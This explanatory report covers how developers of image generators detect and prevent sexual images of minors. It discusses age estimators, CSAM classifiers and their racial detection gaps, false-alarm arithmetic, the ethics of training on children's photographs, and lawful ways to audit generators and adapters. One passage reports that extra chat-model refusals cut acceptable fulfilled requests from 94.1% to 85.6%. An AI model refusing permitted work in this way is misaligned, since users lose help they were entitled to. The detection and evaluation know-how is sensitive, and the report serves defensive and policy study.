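A model trained specifically to recognise minors can replace the age estimator in such a filter. *Underage Detection through a Multi-Task and MultiAge Approach for Screening Minors* (Gaul, Fidalgo and colleagues, 2025) describes one designed for police searches for abuse images. A network already trained on faces converts each face into features. A small additional network uses these to estimate the person's age and the separate probabilities that they are under 12, 15, 18 and 21.

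The training photographs included far fewer children than adults, so the team showed the model pictures from the rarer age groups more often. It left out people aged 15 to 20 when training the model to judge whether someone was under 18, because faces close to that age might confuse the model. The team still used these faces to train the model to estimate age, and the method failed without this shared task.

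The researchers set the model to wrongly pass only 1% of minors as adults in a test of about 39,000 photographs. An ordinary age estimator needed its threshold raised from 18 to 32 to achieve the same rate. To compare the two, they used the F2 score, which combines precision P and detection rate R but gives more weight to detection:

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

| Model and test | Detection rate | Precision | F2 |
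|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary age estimator, main test | 99.0% | 45% | 0.801 |
| Under-18 model, main test | 99% | 56% | 0.857 |
| Ordinary age estimator, harder pictures | 98.1% | 38% | 0.742 |
| Under-18 model, harder pictures | About 99% | 51% | 0.833 |

On the main test, 44% of the people the new model flagged were adults, compared with 55% for the ordinary estimator. The MAE barely changed, falling from 4.18 to 4.07 years, so the new model mainly improved decisions about minors rather than the general accuracy of the estimates. NIST found no such advantage for classifiers built only to decide whether someone is over or under a given age, but it tested commercial algorithms on official photographs, whereas Gaul and colleagues used a mix of mugshots, celebrity pictures and other web images.

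The harder test contained about 20,000 photographs with turned heads, strong expressions, blur or poor lighting. The model's F2 score was lower on this test, but it still found nearly all the minors. The researchers chose this version of the model partly because it did well on the harder pictures. An alternative version scored 0.875 on the main test and 0.813 on the harder one, so part of the chosen version's apparent robustness may come from how it was selected.

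Precision was 92% for test pictures of faces turned far to one side and 31% for blurry ones. It was high for turned faces because most of those pictures came from a collection of children's faces, so nearly any flag was correct, and not because a turned head makes age easier to judge.

The same problem complicates comparisons by race, because most of the Black people in the test were adult men in mugshots. The detection rate is a fairer comparison, since it does not depend on how many adults a group contains. The model missed about 6% of Black and Asian minors and fewer than 1% of White minors. Gaul and colleagues urge caution because the test pictures are unevenly distributed, and most pictures of Black and Asian people come from collections with lower image quality.

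All these tests used photographs of real people with visible faces. They are useful for judging a check on uploads, but they don't measure how often the model would miss an apparent 17-year-old in a generated picture.

### Classifiers trained on confirmed abuse images

Another design uses a single classifier trained on confirmed abuse images, which only authorised organisations may hold. The classifier can learn from the whole picture, including the body and surroundings, so it doesn't need a visible face. Hive, which sells content-detection software, describes an example in its *CSAM Detection API Reference*. Hive's classifier returns separate scores for CSAM, pornography and other content, so it distinguishes illegal material from adult pornography in one step.

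In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) released a classifier of this type, free for approved organisations, along with a model card, a document describing how a model works and how it performed in tests. NCMEC helped train and evaluate the classifier on restricted data from past cases. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls the model card the first for a CSAM classifier. ROOST makes free safety software and worked with OpenAI to distribute the classifier, so it is not neutral.

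According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user uploads than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive images. OpenAI also said that images flagged by the new classifier were about twice as likely to contain abuse, which follows from the first estimate, since finding the same number of abusive images with 52% of the flags makes each flag 1/0.52, or about 1.9, times as likely to be right. Neither figure measures how many abusive images the old tool missed, and the comparison covered uploads, not pictures from OpenAI's own generators.

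Three companies that tried the classifier early reported results. At fal, which hosts image and video generators, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases in which drawings or animations sexualised children. These results can't be ranked against each other because each company measured something different, and fal counted only high-confidence flags.

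The model card also revealed a large racial gap in detection. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, report that the main signal detected 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups.

Rodriguez and colleagues warn that if the test images are representative, the classifier leaves Black children less protected. They add that American racial categories don't measure physical appearance, so the figures don't show which features cause the problem. Image quality or a shortage of training examples could also contribute. Lowering the threshold would find more of the missed images but also flag more harmless pictures of everyone. If a shortage of examples is responsible, better training data would address the cause more directly, but OpenAI depends on other organisations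 for that data.

Other developers have published no comparable cards, so the size of the gap doesn't show that OpenAI's classifier is worse than its competitors'. Gaul and colleagues' detector also missed more Black minors than White ones, and many of the estimators NIST tested had their highest pass rates for minors born in Africa. A developer who buys a classifier without such figures should assume it may have a similar gap until tests show otherwise.

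ROOST notes that the card also reports weaker results for the youngest children and no tests on video. Age estimators have nearly the opposite pattern, in that they rarely mistake young children for adults but often make that error with 17-year-olds. Using the two designs together could therefore catch some images that one alone would miss, but a developer who flags an image when either one does will also get the false alarms of both.

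A classifier trained on past cases may also miss new kinds of material. If its training covers only images that meet the legal definition, it may pass a sexualised picture of a child that falls short of that definition but breaks the company's rules. A filter that combines separate parts is easier to adjust, because the developer can change what counts as sexual without retraining the age estimator.

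### Rules for minors and adults-only settings

Some developers' checks treat pictures of minors differently from pictures of adults. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), for the company's first public video generator, describes a check for separating realistic children from adults. The *Sora 2 System Card* describes a more cautious launch for the next version, in which OpenAI restricted uploads of pictures showing a realistic person, blocked all video uploads and applied stricter thresholds to content involving minors. Restricting uploads protects real children without requiring an age estimate, but it prevents adults from editing pictures of themselves.

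The card also describes stricter limits for users who may be under 18. These limits depend on the user's age, not the age of anyone in the picture. Checking a user's age helps keep adult content away from children, but a verified 40-year-old can still request a picture of a child.

An adults-only setting blocks ordinary pictures of children as well as sexual ones, so a mistake by the nudity detector does less harm. In 2025, Google's documentation for its Imagen generators listed three settings for developers: no people, adults only (the default), or people of all ages. The adults-only setting suits an advertising tool that never needs to depict children, but it doesn't suit a maker of schoolbooks.

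The "adults only" setting needs an age threshold. Google's documentation gave neither the threshold nor the error rates, so a developer who chose the setting could not tell how many apparent teenagers it would let through.

Smaller companies may have less protection than they assume. OpenAI tells developers in *Build with child safety in mind* that its general moderation tool does not replace dedicated CSAM detection, because its category for sexual content involving minors covers only text. OpenAI recommends combining several kinds of detection with human review and testing them regularly.

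### Ninety true flags among 10,000 false ones

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when the pictures it is meant to detect are rare. Suppose a generator produces a million pictures and 100 of them break the rule against sexual images of minors. A filter with a 90% detection rate flags 90 of them and misses 10. If its false alarm rate is 1%, it also flags 9,999 of the other 999,900 pictures. Only 90 of the 10,089 flags are correct, a precision of 0.9%.

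The table applies the same filter to other shares of forbidden pictures. The last row uses roughly the share of sexualised images of children estimated for Grok.

| Forbidden pictures per million | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 5,070 | 4,563 | 9,949 | 31% |

The filter is equally accurate in every row. According to ROOST, OpenAI's card also explains why precision on a test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic.

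If an old tool produced the 10,089 flags in the example and a new one achieved the 48% reduction with the same 90 correct flags, precision would rise from 0.9% to 1.7%. Reviewers would have about half as many flags to check, but more than 98% of them would still be wrong.

The false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000 for half of the flags to be correct. A developer can get closer to this by running a second, different check on the flagged pictures. If the second check also has a 90% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate, and its errors are unrelated to the first check's, 81 correct flags and about 100 false alarms remain. Precision rises to 45%, but missed pictures rise from 10 to 19. The gain would be smaller if both checks mistook the same young-looking adults for minors.

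Human review can remove most of the remaining false alarms, but it takes time. If a reviewer spends 20 seconds on each picture, the original 10,089 flags take 56 hours. A service that makes ten million pictures a day would need about 70 full-time reviewers, and they would disagree about many figures who look close to 18. With the second check, the same service would have about 1,800 flags a day, which would take ten hours to review.

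### Who bears the errors

When a check misses an edited photograph of a real child, that child is harmed, and the picture can circulate for years. A missed picture of a wholly generated child has no identifiable victim, but it adds to the material that analysts have to examine when they search for real children in danger. When checks miss some children more often than others, those children face a greater risk of having edited photographs of them circulate.

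False alarms mainly affect young adults and people who make pictures of them. Strict refusals also affect users whose requests have nothing to do with sex or children. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compared the company's image checks with and without additional refusals by the chat model. The refusals raised the share of test cases with a safe outcome from 95.5% to 97.1%, which cut unsafe outcomes by about a third. But the share of acceptable requests that the system correctly fulfilled fell from 94.1% to 85.6%, so wrongful refusals more than doubled.

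The harm from a false alarm depends on what the company does next. If it blocks a sexual picture of a generated woman who looks 20, the user loses a picture and no real person in it is affected. A wrongful ban or police report is far more serious. This could happen if a 20-year-old woman uploads a beach photograph of herself and the software estimates her age as 16. She could prove her age with her passport, but only if the company lets her appeal before it acts.

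A company can therefore use a low threshold for blocking sexual pictures and require much stronger evidence for a ban or a report. OpenAI now takes intermediate steps when people use ChatGPT to look for abusive material. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI shows a warning, deletes the conversation and suspends access for 24 hours, and that repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities. Organisations that use OpenAI's new classifier must have the capacity for human review of flagged pictures and for reporting abuse to NCMEC. With a precision of 0.9%, automatic reporting would send investigators about 111 harmless pictures for every abusive one.

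## Can these tools be built without photographs of children?

Software normally learns to recognise children from photographs of real children, many copied from the web without consent. In *Facial Age Estimation*, Guest, Lievens and colleagues (2025) describe a paradox in which privacy law pushes developers to collect as little personal data as possible, but an estimator that works equally well for everyone needs the faces of children from every group, including minorities and children whose health affects their appearance. People who want to remove children's pictures from datasets face the same problem. Caetano and colleagues acknowledge that the models they used to search for children may have been trained on problematic data themselves.

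### Identifiable children in LAION-5B

Human Rights Watch (2024) examined a tiny part of LAION-5B and found 170 photographs of Brazilian children from at least ten states. A month later, Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024) reported 190 photographs of Australian children. Some captions or web addresses included the child's name. One caption gave the full names of two boys, their ages (three and four), and the name of their preschool.

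Many of the pictures came from family blogs, school websites or photo-sharing pages that few people had visited, and an ordinary web search didn't seem to find them. One was a frame from a YouTube video that its creator had set to "unlisted" to protect the people in it. So a scraper can reach pictures that families may not have meant to make public.

The organisation reviewed fewer than 6,000 of the dataset's 5.85 billion entries (under 0.0001%). It doesn't describe the sample as random, so these counts can't be scaled up to the whole dataset. LAION confirmed the findings and promised to remove the photographs, but disputed that models trained on the dataset could reproduce personal data exactly. It also argued that children and their guardians were responsible for taking the pictures off the web, which is a lot to ask of families who have never heard of the dataset. By September 2024, the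 number of children identified had risen to 362 Australians and 358 Brazilians, and Human Rights Watch's *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (2024) confirmed that LAION had removed their pictures.

The evidence of harm is strongest for edited photographs. At least 85 girls in Brazil reported that classmates had used AI to turn photographs from the girls' social media profiles into sexual images, and about 50 girls in Melbourne reported similar abuse. Human Rights Watch's *Australia School Photos Scraped for AI-Fueled Image Misuse* (2026) adds that Australia's online safety regulator received over 100 reports about misused school photographs in the first three months of 2026. The abuser in these cases starts with a photograph of the victim, so removing that photograph from a training set would not have protected her directly. Training on photographs of children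 contributes to the harm less directly, by making a generator better at depicting children in general.

A detector returns an age or a yes-or-no answer, so nobody can use it to make a picture of a child. The risks of training one come mainly from collecting and storing the photographs, which can leak or be reused in other projects, and from using them without permission.

### Principles for children's data

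UNICEF and The GovLab, a research centre at New York University, set out seven principles for such decisions. Young, Campo and Verhulst (2019), in *Responsible Data for Children*, wrote them mainly for aid organisations, but other researchers now apply them to AI datasets. Any use of children's data should be:

- purpose-driven, with a clearly stated benefit for children
- people-centric, putting the needs and expectations of children and their caregivers before efficiency
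- participatory, with children, caregivers and communities having a say
- protective of children's rights
- proportional, with no more data kept, and for no longer, than the purpose requires
- professionally accountable, with named people responsible
- designed to prevent harm at every stage, from collection to deletion.

A detector that protects children easily meets the first principle. Using scraped photographs to train it breaks the rules on re-use, which require a new use to have a legal basis and to be consistent with the original purpose and consent. A parent who posted a birthday picture for relatives, for example, did not agree to its use in training software.

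But the principles don't strictly require consent. Under the people-centric principle, data use should rest on "some combination" of consent, clear understanding, a demonstrable service to children's interests and a legal mandate. Young and colleagues also warn against "missed use", which means failing to use data that could have helped children. A developer could be criticised on that ground for refusing to use any photographs of children if its filter then misses children.

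European data protection law is similarly open to interpretation. Guest and colleagues explain that its special restrictions on biometric data apply when the data is used to uniquely identify a person, which an age estimator doesn't do. But a face can also reveal ethnicity or a health condition, which the law treats as sensitive too. Guest and colleagues list the legal basis for training on scraped faces as an unresolved question.

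### Training an estimator only on adults

The simplest solution would be an estimator that learns from adults how faces age and extends the pattern to children. In *Toward Ethical Facial Age Estimation*, Petrucci, Ribeiro and Avila (2026) tested whether existing methods can do this. They divided six well-known photo collections by age, using people aged 18 to 59 for training and keeping everyone under 18 for the final test. To choose training settings without looking at children, they used people aged 60 and over, who were also missing from the training data, as a substitute. The substitute is imperfect because old age changes faces quite differently from growing up.

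The team compared nine methods, covering regression, classification by age, spread-out age labels and ordinal ranking. The table gives the average error of the nine methods on each collection.

| Collection | Ages of the minors | Minors' photographs | MAE for adults (years) | MAE for minors (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORPH (mugshots) | 16–17 | 3,335 | 3.05 | 3.56 |
| AFAD (social network profiles) | 15–17 | 6,154 | 3.09 | 4.75 |
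| CACD2000 (celebrities) | 16–17 | 3,242 | 6.25 | 13.20 |
| APPA-REAL (mixed photographs) | 0–17 | 1,127 | 3.82 | 15.32 |
| AgeDB (public figures) | 1–17 | 95 | 8.13 | 17.76 |
| UTKFace (web photographs) | 0–17 | 4,527 | 4.70 | 17.80 |
| Average of the six | | | 4.84 | 12.07 |

The error for minors was about two and a half times the error for adults. It varied little by method, averaging between 11.2 and 13.0 years.

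Petrucci and colleagues summarise the result as a 46.4% loss of performance compared with ordinary training on all ages, and 52.8% for the worst method. These percentages understate the problem. They are based on the harmonic mean H of the adult error S and the minors' error U:

H = 2SU / (S + U)

The researchers chose the harmonic mean, H, because it penalises methods that do well on one group and badly on the other. It does this for accuracy scores, because it is pulled towards the lower number, which is the worse result. When the numbers are errors, the lower one is the better result, so H can stay low even if the error for one group is very large. If the adult error is 4 years and the minors' error is 12, H is 6. If the minors' error were 1,000 years, H would still be just under 8. The errors in the table are a better guide, but the study gives no separate figure for minors under ordinary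 training, so we don't know exactly how much accuracy is lost by leaving minors out.

### Why children come out as adults

The errors are mostly overestimates, which are the most dangerous kind for a filter. Petrucci and colleagues found that estimates for children cluster at nearby ages the model saw in training, so children come out as young adults.

The design of the methods explains much of this. When a classifier such as DEX is trained without minors, its outputs for ages 0 to 17 are never the right answer, so training pushes them towards zero for every face. If all the probability lies on ages of 18 and over, the estimate can't be lower than 18.

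Ordinal ranking fails in a similar way. It estimates age by counting the yes answers to a series of questions: "older than 0?", "older than 1?" and so on. When everyone in the training set is an adult, the correct answer to the first 18 questions, up to "older than 17?", is always yes. The network can learn to give those answers regardless of the face, and it would then estimate a toddler's age as at least 18.

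Spreading each label over neighbouring ages helps only with ages just under 18. The label for an 18-year-old gives some weight to 16 and 17, but practically none to 10. A plain regression model could in principle return any number, including 8, but it was never trained to return one that low. The features that separate a 30-year-old from a 50-year-old, such as wrinkles, are probably little help in telling a 6-year-old from a 12-year-old.

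Only part of the error arises because estimates can't go below 18. An estimate of exactly 18 is 18 years too high for a newborn and less for anyone older, so an average error of 17.8 years on UTKFace means that many children were estimated to be well above 18. If the minors in CACD2000 are 16 and 17, as the researchers' description of the collection implies, an error of 13 years means they were estimated to be about 30. But the collection's ages come from celebrities' birth years and the dates attached to web pictures, so some of these "minors" may be mislabeled adults.

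A safety margin could make the method partly usable. On the mugshots, estimates for 16- and 17-year-olds were off by only three and a half years, so a typical estimate would be around 20, and a threshold of 25 would flag most of them. However, the study doesn't report how many minors pass at any threshold. Young children are the easiest minors to catch with ordinary training, but a developer couldn't count on that with adults-only training, because the error is larger on the collections that include young children.

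The experiment still used 18,480 photographs of minors for testing, and the researchers acknowledge that this carries its own risks. All nine methods also started from a network trained on ImageNet, a general collection of web pictures that probably includes some children.

### Generated children as training data

A developer could instead train an estimator on generated faces, which belong to no real person. Götzinger and Frick tried this in *When Synthetic Faces Fail* (2026), using 199 small add-ons to an image generator, each trained on real faces of one age and gender. Each add-on produced 150 pictures, 29,850 in total, so every age was equally represented.

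Estimators trained on these pictures did much worse than those trained on real photographs. Their errors on real people were between 21 and 27 years at every age, including ages for which the add-ons had plenty of examples. For comparison, always guessing 50 would give an average error of 25 years if people's ages were spread evenly from 0 to 99.

The faces looked plausible but didn't show the intended ages. When the researchers replaced the intended ages with estimates from an existing age estimator, the error fell by about half but was still more than ten years. The existing estimator presumably learned from photographs of real people, so this method still depends on them indirectly.

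Generated pictures have worked better for other tasks. In *Synthetic-Child*, Zeng (2026) trained software to recognise how children sit at a desk, using 11,900 generated pictures and no photographs of real children. On about 300 photographs of real children, the software scored 71.2 on a standard 100-point measure, 12.5 points more than a version trained on adults. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025), a review of 25 synthetic datasets for face recognition, concluded that such data can replace real faces.

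The difference probably lies in where the label comes from. In the posture study, a three-dimensional body model fixed the position of each joint before the generator drew the picture, so software could check that the picture matched. In face recognition, the label only records which pictures show the same person. For age, the label is the age the developer requested, which generators often miss by several years. A synthetic dataset for age estimation therefore needs people to judge the apparent age of every face, and their judgments will sometimes differ.

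Photographs of real children are also still used at an earlier stage, to train the generator that makes the synthetic ones. *Mitigating Longitudinal Performance Degradation in Child Face Recognition Using Synthetic Data* (2026) trained a generator on photographs of real children and used it to make extra pictures of children. Zeng's generator was a general-purpose model that presumably learned to depict children from scraped pictures. A company that removes children from its own generator's training data would need a second generator that can depict them, and would have to keep it secure.

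Guest and colleagues suggest combining generated and real pictures in training. They also ask whether it is acceptable to test a system that affects real children on generated ones. Relying on generated pictures for the final test seems hard to justify, because a developer would learn only how well the software handles the generator's depictions of children.

### Asking guardians, children and former children

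A developer who needs real photographs of children can ask for them, but a parent or guardian has to consent on a young child's behalf. *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation* (2023) argues that this consent alone overlooks the child's views and dignity. It recommends also seeking the child's assent, an informed and voluntary agreement without the legal force of consent. Whether a child can meaningfully assent depends on age, since a 14-year-old can but a baby can't. A child may also regret a decision made at six, so consent needs to be renewable and easy to withdraw.

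Researchers have often relied on photographs being public instead of asking for consent. To test whether a generator could learn a particular child's likeness, Creţu and colleagues took pictures from a child celebrity's public social media profiles. They believed at the time that posting the pictures indicated the child's consent to their being public. They now write that, ideally, they would have sought consent from both the child and a parent.

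The My Pictures Matter project asks adults for photographs of themselves as children, which avoids consent by proxy. The AiLECS Lab, which Monash University runs with the Australian Federal Police, collects the pictures for use in software that detects abuse material. iTnews' *AFP, Monash Uni crowdsource images to train AI to detect child abuse* reported a target of at least 100,000 images in six months. According to *The perpetual twilight of records* (Rolan and Lewis, 2024), contributors give an email address and state their age in each picture, and the lab promises not to use the pictures for facial recognition. Contributors can withdraw a single picture or everything, and one did so after realising that another person in a photograph had not agreed.

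Contributors' stated ages should be more accurate than a stranger's guess, but the lab can't verify them. It also can't check that everyone else in a picture has consented. Volunteers are unlikely to represent all groups equally, and some people distrust a project that involves the police. Some survivors of abuse asked whether they could send ordinary photographs from the years when the abuse was happening. The lab welcomed them and took the question as a sign of trust.

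The age of the photographs is another difficulty. A 45-year-old's childhood pictures come from the 1980s and 1990s. If a developer trained a detector on these and recent pictures of adults, it could learn to associate faded colours and film grain with childhood and then miss children in sharp modern pictures. Adding pictures of adults from the same decades would reduce this problem, as would recruiting contributors who have just turned 18.

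### Using data that authorities already hold

Governments hold millions of children's passport and visa photographs with documented birth dates. An authority could train an age estimator on its own servers, where NIST-style testing of companies' software already offers a precedent, and give developers the model without the photographs. This would greatly reduce the risk of leaks. But families supplied the photographs to get travel documents, so the new use would still need a legal basis and, under the UNICEF and GovLab principles, would have to be consistent with the original purpose. Posed portraits would also be of limited help with children in crowds or seen from behind.

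Rolan and Lewis object that research using the abuse images held by police forces and organisations such as NCMEC risks ignoring the victims' wishes. They add that seized material doesn't necessarily cover all regions, ethnic groups and ages well.

Monash University's *Handle with care* reports what some survivors think about authorised uses of such images, including research and prevention. The study drew on interviews with 13 survivors and 11 professionals, and on 87 anonymous survey responses. In a joint statement, participants wrote that for many of them, even lawful use "can feel like a continuation of the original harm". Some wanted to be told about each use and others did not, so the researchers recommend a notification scheme that survivors can choose to join. The study is too small to establish how common each view is, but it shows that some survivors can find even well-intentioned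 use harmful.

### Can a protective use wrong a child?

The case for using children's photographs is that a detector trained only on adults will, with current methods, mistake many children for adults, and some of the pictures it lets through may show the abuse of a real child. By comparison, a child whose school photograph helps to train a detector is usually harmed very little, since the software can't display the picture and the child will probably never know. Excluding children can also hurt the groups that most need protection. If a developer collects no pictures of Black children out of respect for their privacy, the detector will probably protect Black children least.

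But a person can be wronged without suffering any noticeable harm, as when someone reads a stranger's diary and puts it back. Rolan and Lewis take this view, arguing that technology meant to prevent the exploitation of children should not depend on exploitative data practices. Most of the children in the photographs are also not the ones who benefit. A developer who says that the use is "for children" is putting some children at risk to protect others, without asking any of them. The finished model may also be used for purposes other than protection. Petrucci and colleagues note that the same kind of age estimator can be used for surveillance or profiling.

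Both arguments have force, but people often conclude too much from the first. It shows that a detector needs some photographs of children, but the failure of adults-only training is no evidence that those photographs have to be scraped. A good test set needs thousands of pictures, as the hand-labelled benchmarks show, and a project like My Pictures Matter could plausibly supply that many with consent. Training may need far more, though perhaps not if the developer starts with a general model and uses the consented photographs only to train it to estimate age. A developer who claims that scraping is necessary is guessing, because nobody has published a comparison of detectors trained on, say, 10,000, 100,000 and a million consented photographs.

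The law may soon restrict which photographs of children developers can use to build these tools. Human Rights Watch wants Australia's planned Children's Online Privacy Code, published as a draft in March 2026, to ban the scraping of children's photographs for AI training. Its proposed wording makes no exception for safety tools. Under such a ban, developers would need a detector to find the children in their scraped data, and would have to train it on photographs that people had agreed to provide.

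## How can a generator be tested without making illegal images?

Developers can test an age estimator on photographs that people have agreed to provide. But in many countries it is a crime to test a generator by asking it for sexual images of children and looking at the results. The lawful alternatives mostly test for something narrower, and only testing by specially authorised bodies would directly show whether a generator can depict minors sexually.

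### When a successful test is a crime

In the United States, even a failed attempt to generate CSAM is illegal, whatever the intent, according to *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026). British law also covers making and possessing AI-generated abuse images. Lord Hanson, writing as a Home Office minister in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025), said that companies testing whether a generator can produce such images are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk". A tester could commit an offence by creating one inadvertently, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025).

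Companies have a reason not to look for weaknesses in their generators, because a test that exposes one leaves the company in possession of an illegal image.

Even with legal permission, testers could not prove a generator safe because, as Creţu and colleagues point out, nobody can try every prompt with every pattern of starting noise.

### What a child wearing glasses can stand in for

In the proxy experiment described earlier, filtered generators could still depict a child wearing glasses within about a dozen attempts. This is good evidence that the generators could depict children and combine them with a common object despite the filters.

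The glasses test is much weaker evidence about sexual content. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that CSAM is more complex than their proxy and that a generator's abilities may differ between the two. Their pictures all involved faces, many showed no body, and any bodies were clothed, so the test didn't cover body poses or pictures without a face. They assumed that glasses represent the general problem of combining concepts, but they can't confirm this because the necessary experiment is illegal where they work.

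The error could go in either direction. A generator trained on a lot of adult pornography might add sexual content about as easily as glasses, while one trained without sexual content would probably do so much less easily. A harmless proxy that is harder to generate might be a better test, but the researchers note that it could require larger training datasets, because an unfiltered generator has to be able to depict the proxy.

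Researchers also have to decide what counts as a failure. Because raters often disagreed about whether a picture showed a child, Creţu and colleagues argue that filtering should aim to make a generator useless to offenders rather than to prevent all CSAM. That aim is practical for research, but a developer who used it as the only standard could approve a generator that still produces illegal images, since a picture can be useless to an offender and still break the law.

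The same team used a second proxy to imitate a perfect filter. They took a generator released before a particular Pokémon character existed, so its training data could not have included pictures of the character. About 100 attempts to produce the character from written descriptions failed, though the true success rate could have been as high as 3%. After further training on pictures of the character, the generator could depict it.

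This proxy probably overstates how well a perfect child filter would work. A generator trained without children would still have learned from millions of adults, whose faces and bodies resemble a child's much more than anything in the data resembled the new character.

Proxy tests can also put real people at risk. The likeness test mentioned earlier involved three celebrity children. The researchers kept the children's identities secret, had only five colleagues judge the results and promised to delete the models.

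Anyone with access to a generator, including customers and journalists, can run a proxy test. If a developer claims to have trained a generator without minors, a tester can request ordinary pictures of young children. Convincing results on many attempts would be strong evidence against the claim. Failure to produce such pictures would be weaker evidence for it, because a closed-weight service may block the request. No such test can establish that the generator is unable to depict minors sexually.

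### An audit that stops before the picture

People often specialise an open-weight generator with an adapter, a small file of changes to its internal numbers. The most common kind is the LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Most adapters are harmless, such as those that imitate a painting style, but offenders also make adapters that produce CSAM, sometimes of a particular child. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) explains that sites hosting adapters usually moderate them using descriptions, tags, user reports and sample pictures.

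Suriyakumar and colleagues, from MIT, Boston University and Thorn, developed a way to check an adapter without making a picture. Their program adds the adapter to its generator, feeds in random noise without a prompt, and records the activity in the middle layers while the generator processes the noise. It never converts the result into an image. Repeating this with m samples of noise gives the adapter a numerical signature:

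signature = (1/m) × Σ h(j), for j from 1 to m

Here h(j) is the recorded activity for noise sample j, averaged over the processing steps. A simple classifier trained on the signatures of adapters with known purposes then predicts whether a new adapter was trained on ordinary pictures, adult pornography or CSAM.

Because of the legal risk, the researchers never held any CSAM adapters, which all stayed with authorised organisations. They also chose not to adjust the noise to make the classifier more accurate, because the adjusted noise might lead towards illegal images and the law might treat the change as intent to make them.

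They first tested the method on about 2,000 adapters they had trained themselves, half on ordinary pictures and half on adult pornography. A classifier could do well on such a test by recognising the photo collections instead of what they depict. With two of the three generators, the signatures separated pornography from ordinary pictures but barely separated one ordinary collection from another, which suggests the signatures reflect content. With the third, Stable Diffusion XL, they seemed to reflect both content and collection.

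The main test used CSAM adapters and other adapters from the hosting site Civitai. The method detected every CSAM adapter, but there were few of them, so the last column gives the highest miss rate still plausible after a perfect result on a sample of that size.

| Generator | CSAM adapters tested | Detected | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 18 | 15% |
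| Stable Diffusion XL | 34 | 34 | 8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 74 | 4% |

Suriyakumar and colleagues describe the results as evidence that the groups can be separated, and do not claim near-perfect detection in practice. WebWire's July 2026 announcement, *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, is less careful and reports "100 percent accuracy" without the sample sizes.

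The highest false alarm rate was 4.2%, for ordinary FLUX adapters. For adapters trained on adult pornography, the paper reports 1.9% with FLUX in one place and 2–4% across the generators in another. Some of these may be correct detections, because people who upload pornographic adapters could have trained them partly on CSAM.

As with output filters, most flags would be wrong if adapters made for CSAM were rare. If 100 of 100,000 uploads were such adapters and the false alarm rate were 2%, only about one flag in 21 would be correct. Reviewers couldn't check doubtful cases by running the adapter, since that could produce an illegal image. They would have to rely on its description, its sample pictures and the uploader's history.

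Offenders may also try to disguise adapters. The researchers tested one simple disguise on adapters for adult content. A rival method's score fell from 0.92 to 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, while the new method's score rose slightly. The researchers call for more research on other disguises.

*Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* describes a method that needs even less computation. It identifies an adapter's purpose from its weights, without running the generator. That would make it easier to screen a whole site and remove any risk of making an illegal image by accident.

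Hosting sites, child-protection organisations and police could use these audits without the uploader's cooperation. But the audits can't yet check a developer's claim about its main generator. The method by Suriyakumar and colleagues detects whether somebody trained an adapter directly on abusive material, not whether a general-purpose generator can combine children with sexual content learned from separate pictures. The researchers leave open whether a similar method could work on whole generators. Training a classifier for that would require many generators whose training data is known, and far fewer of those exist than adapters.

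### Britain's approved testers

The UK has created a legal route to the direct test. According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, ministers can make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to specified offences. The defence covers tests of whether someone made or adapted a technology to produce prohibited material, and tests of whether a technology could be used to produce it. The second kind of test matters most for general-purpose generators, whose developers did not design them for abuse. Prohibited material includes CSAM, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

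The regulations can set conditions and fees for an authorisation, and can make it an offence, punishable by a fine, for testers to break the conditions. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but ministers can then authorise individual testers without another vote. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers. Ministers could also authorise civil servants.

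The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) became law on 29 April 2026, but it did not immediately make testing lawful. The UK government's May factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), describes the defence as a power for ministers to permit testing, so it protects nobody until they have made the regulations and authorised a tester. Only some parts of the Act took effect on 29 June, according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a briefing by the law firm DWF.

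The Act also creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a generator designed for CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. In August 2026 the official text marked this offence as not yet in force. Once it takes effect, auditors may need permission even for tests that make no pictures, because they would possess the abusive adapters. The Act has defences for people who act to prevent or investigate crime, for the intelligence agencies and for Ofcom, the online safety regulator. A company could argue that its audit prevents crime, but it would have to prove this after being charged, whereas an authorisation would establish in advance that the audit is lawful.

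An authorised charity could directly check a developer's claim that its generator can't depict minors sexually. It could test an open-weight generator without asking the developer, but would need the developer to provide access to a closed-weight one. A developer could also test its own product, but outsiders would have to trust its reported results. Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* reports that the children's charity NSPCC welcomed the reform but wanted testing to be mandatory. That demand is reasonable because the developers with the weakest safeguards have the least reason to volunteer.

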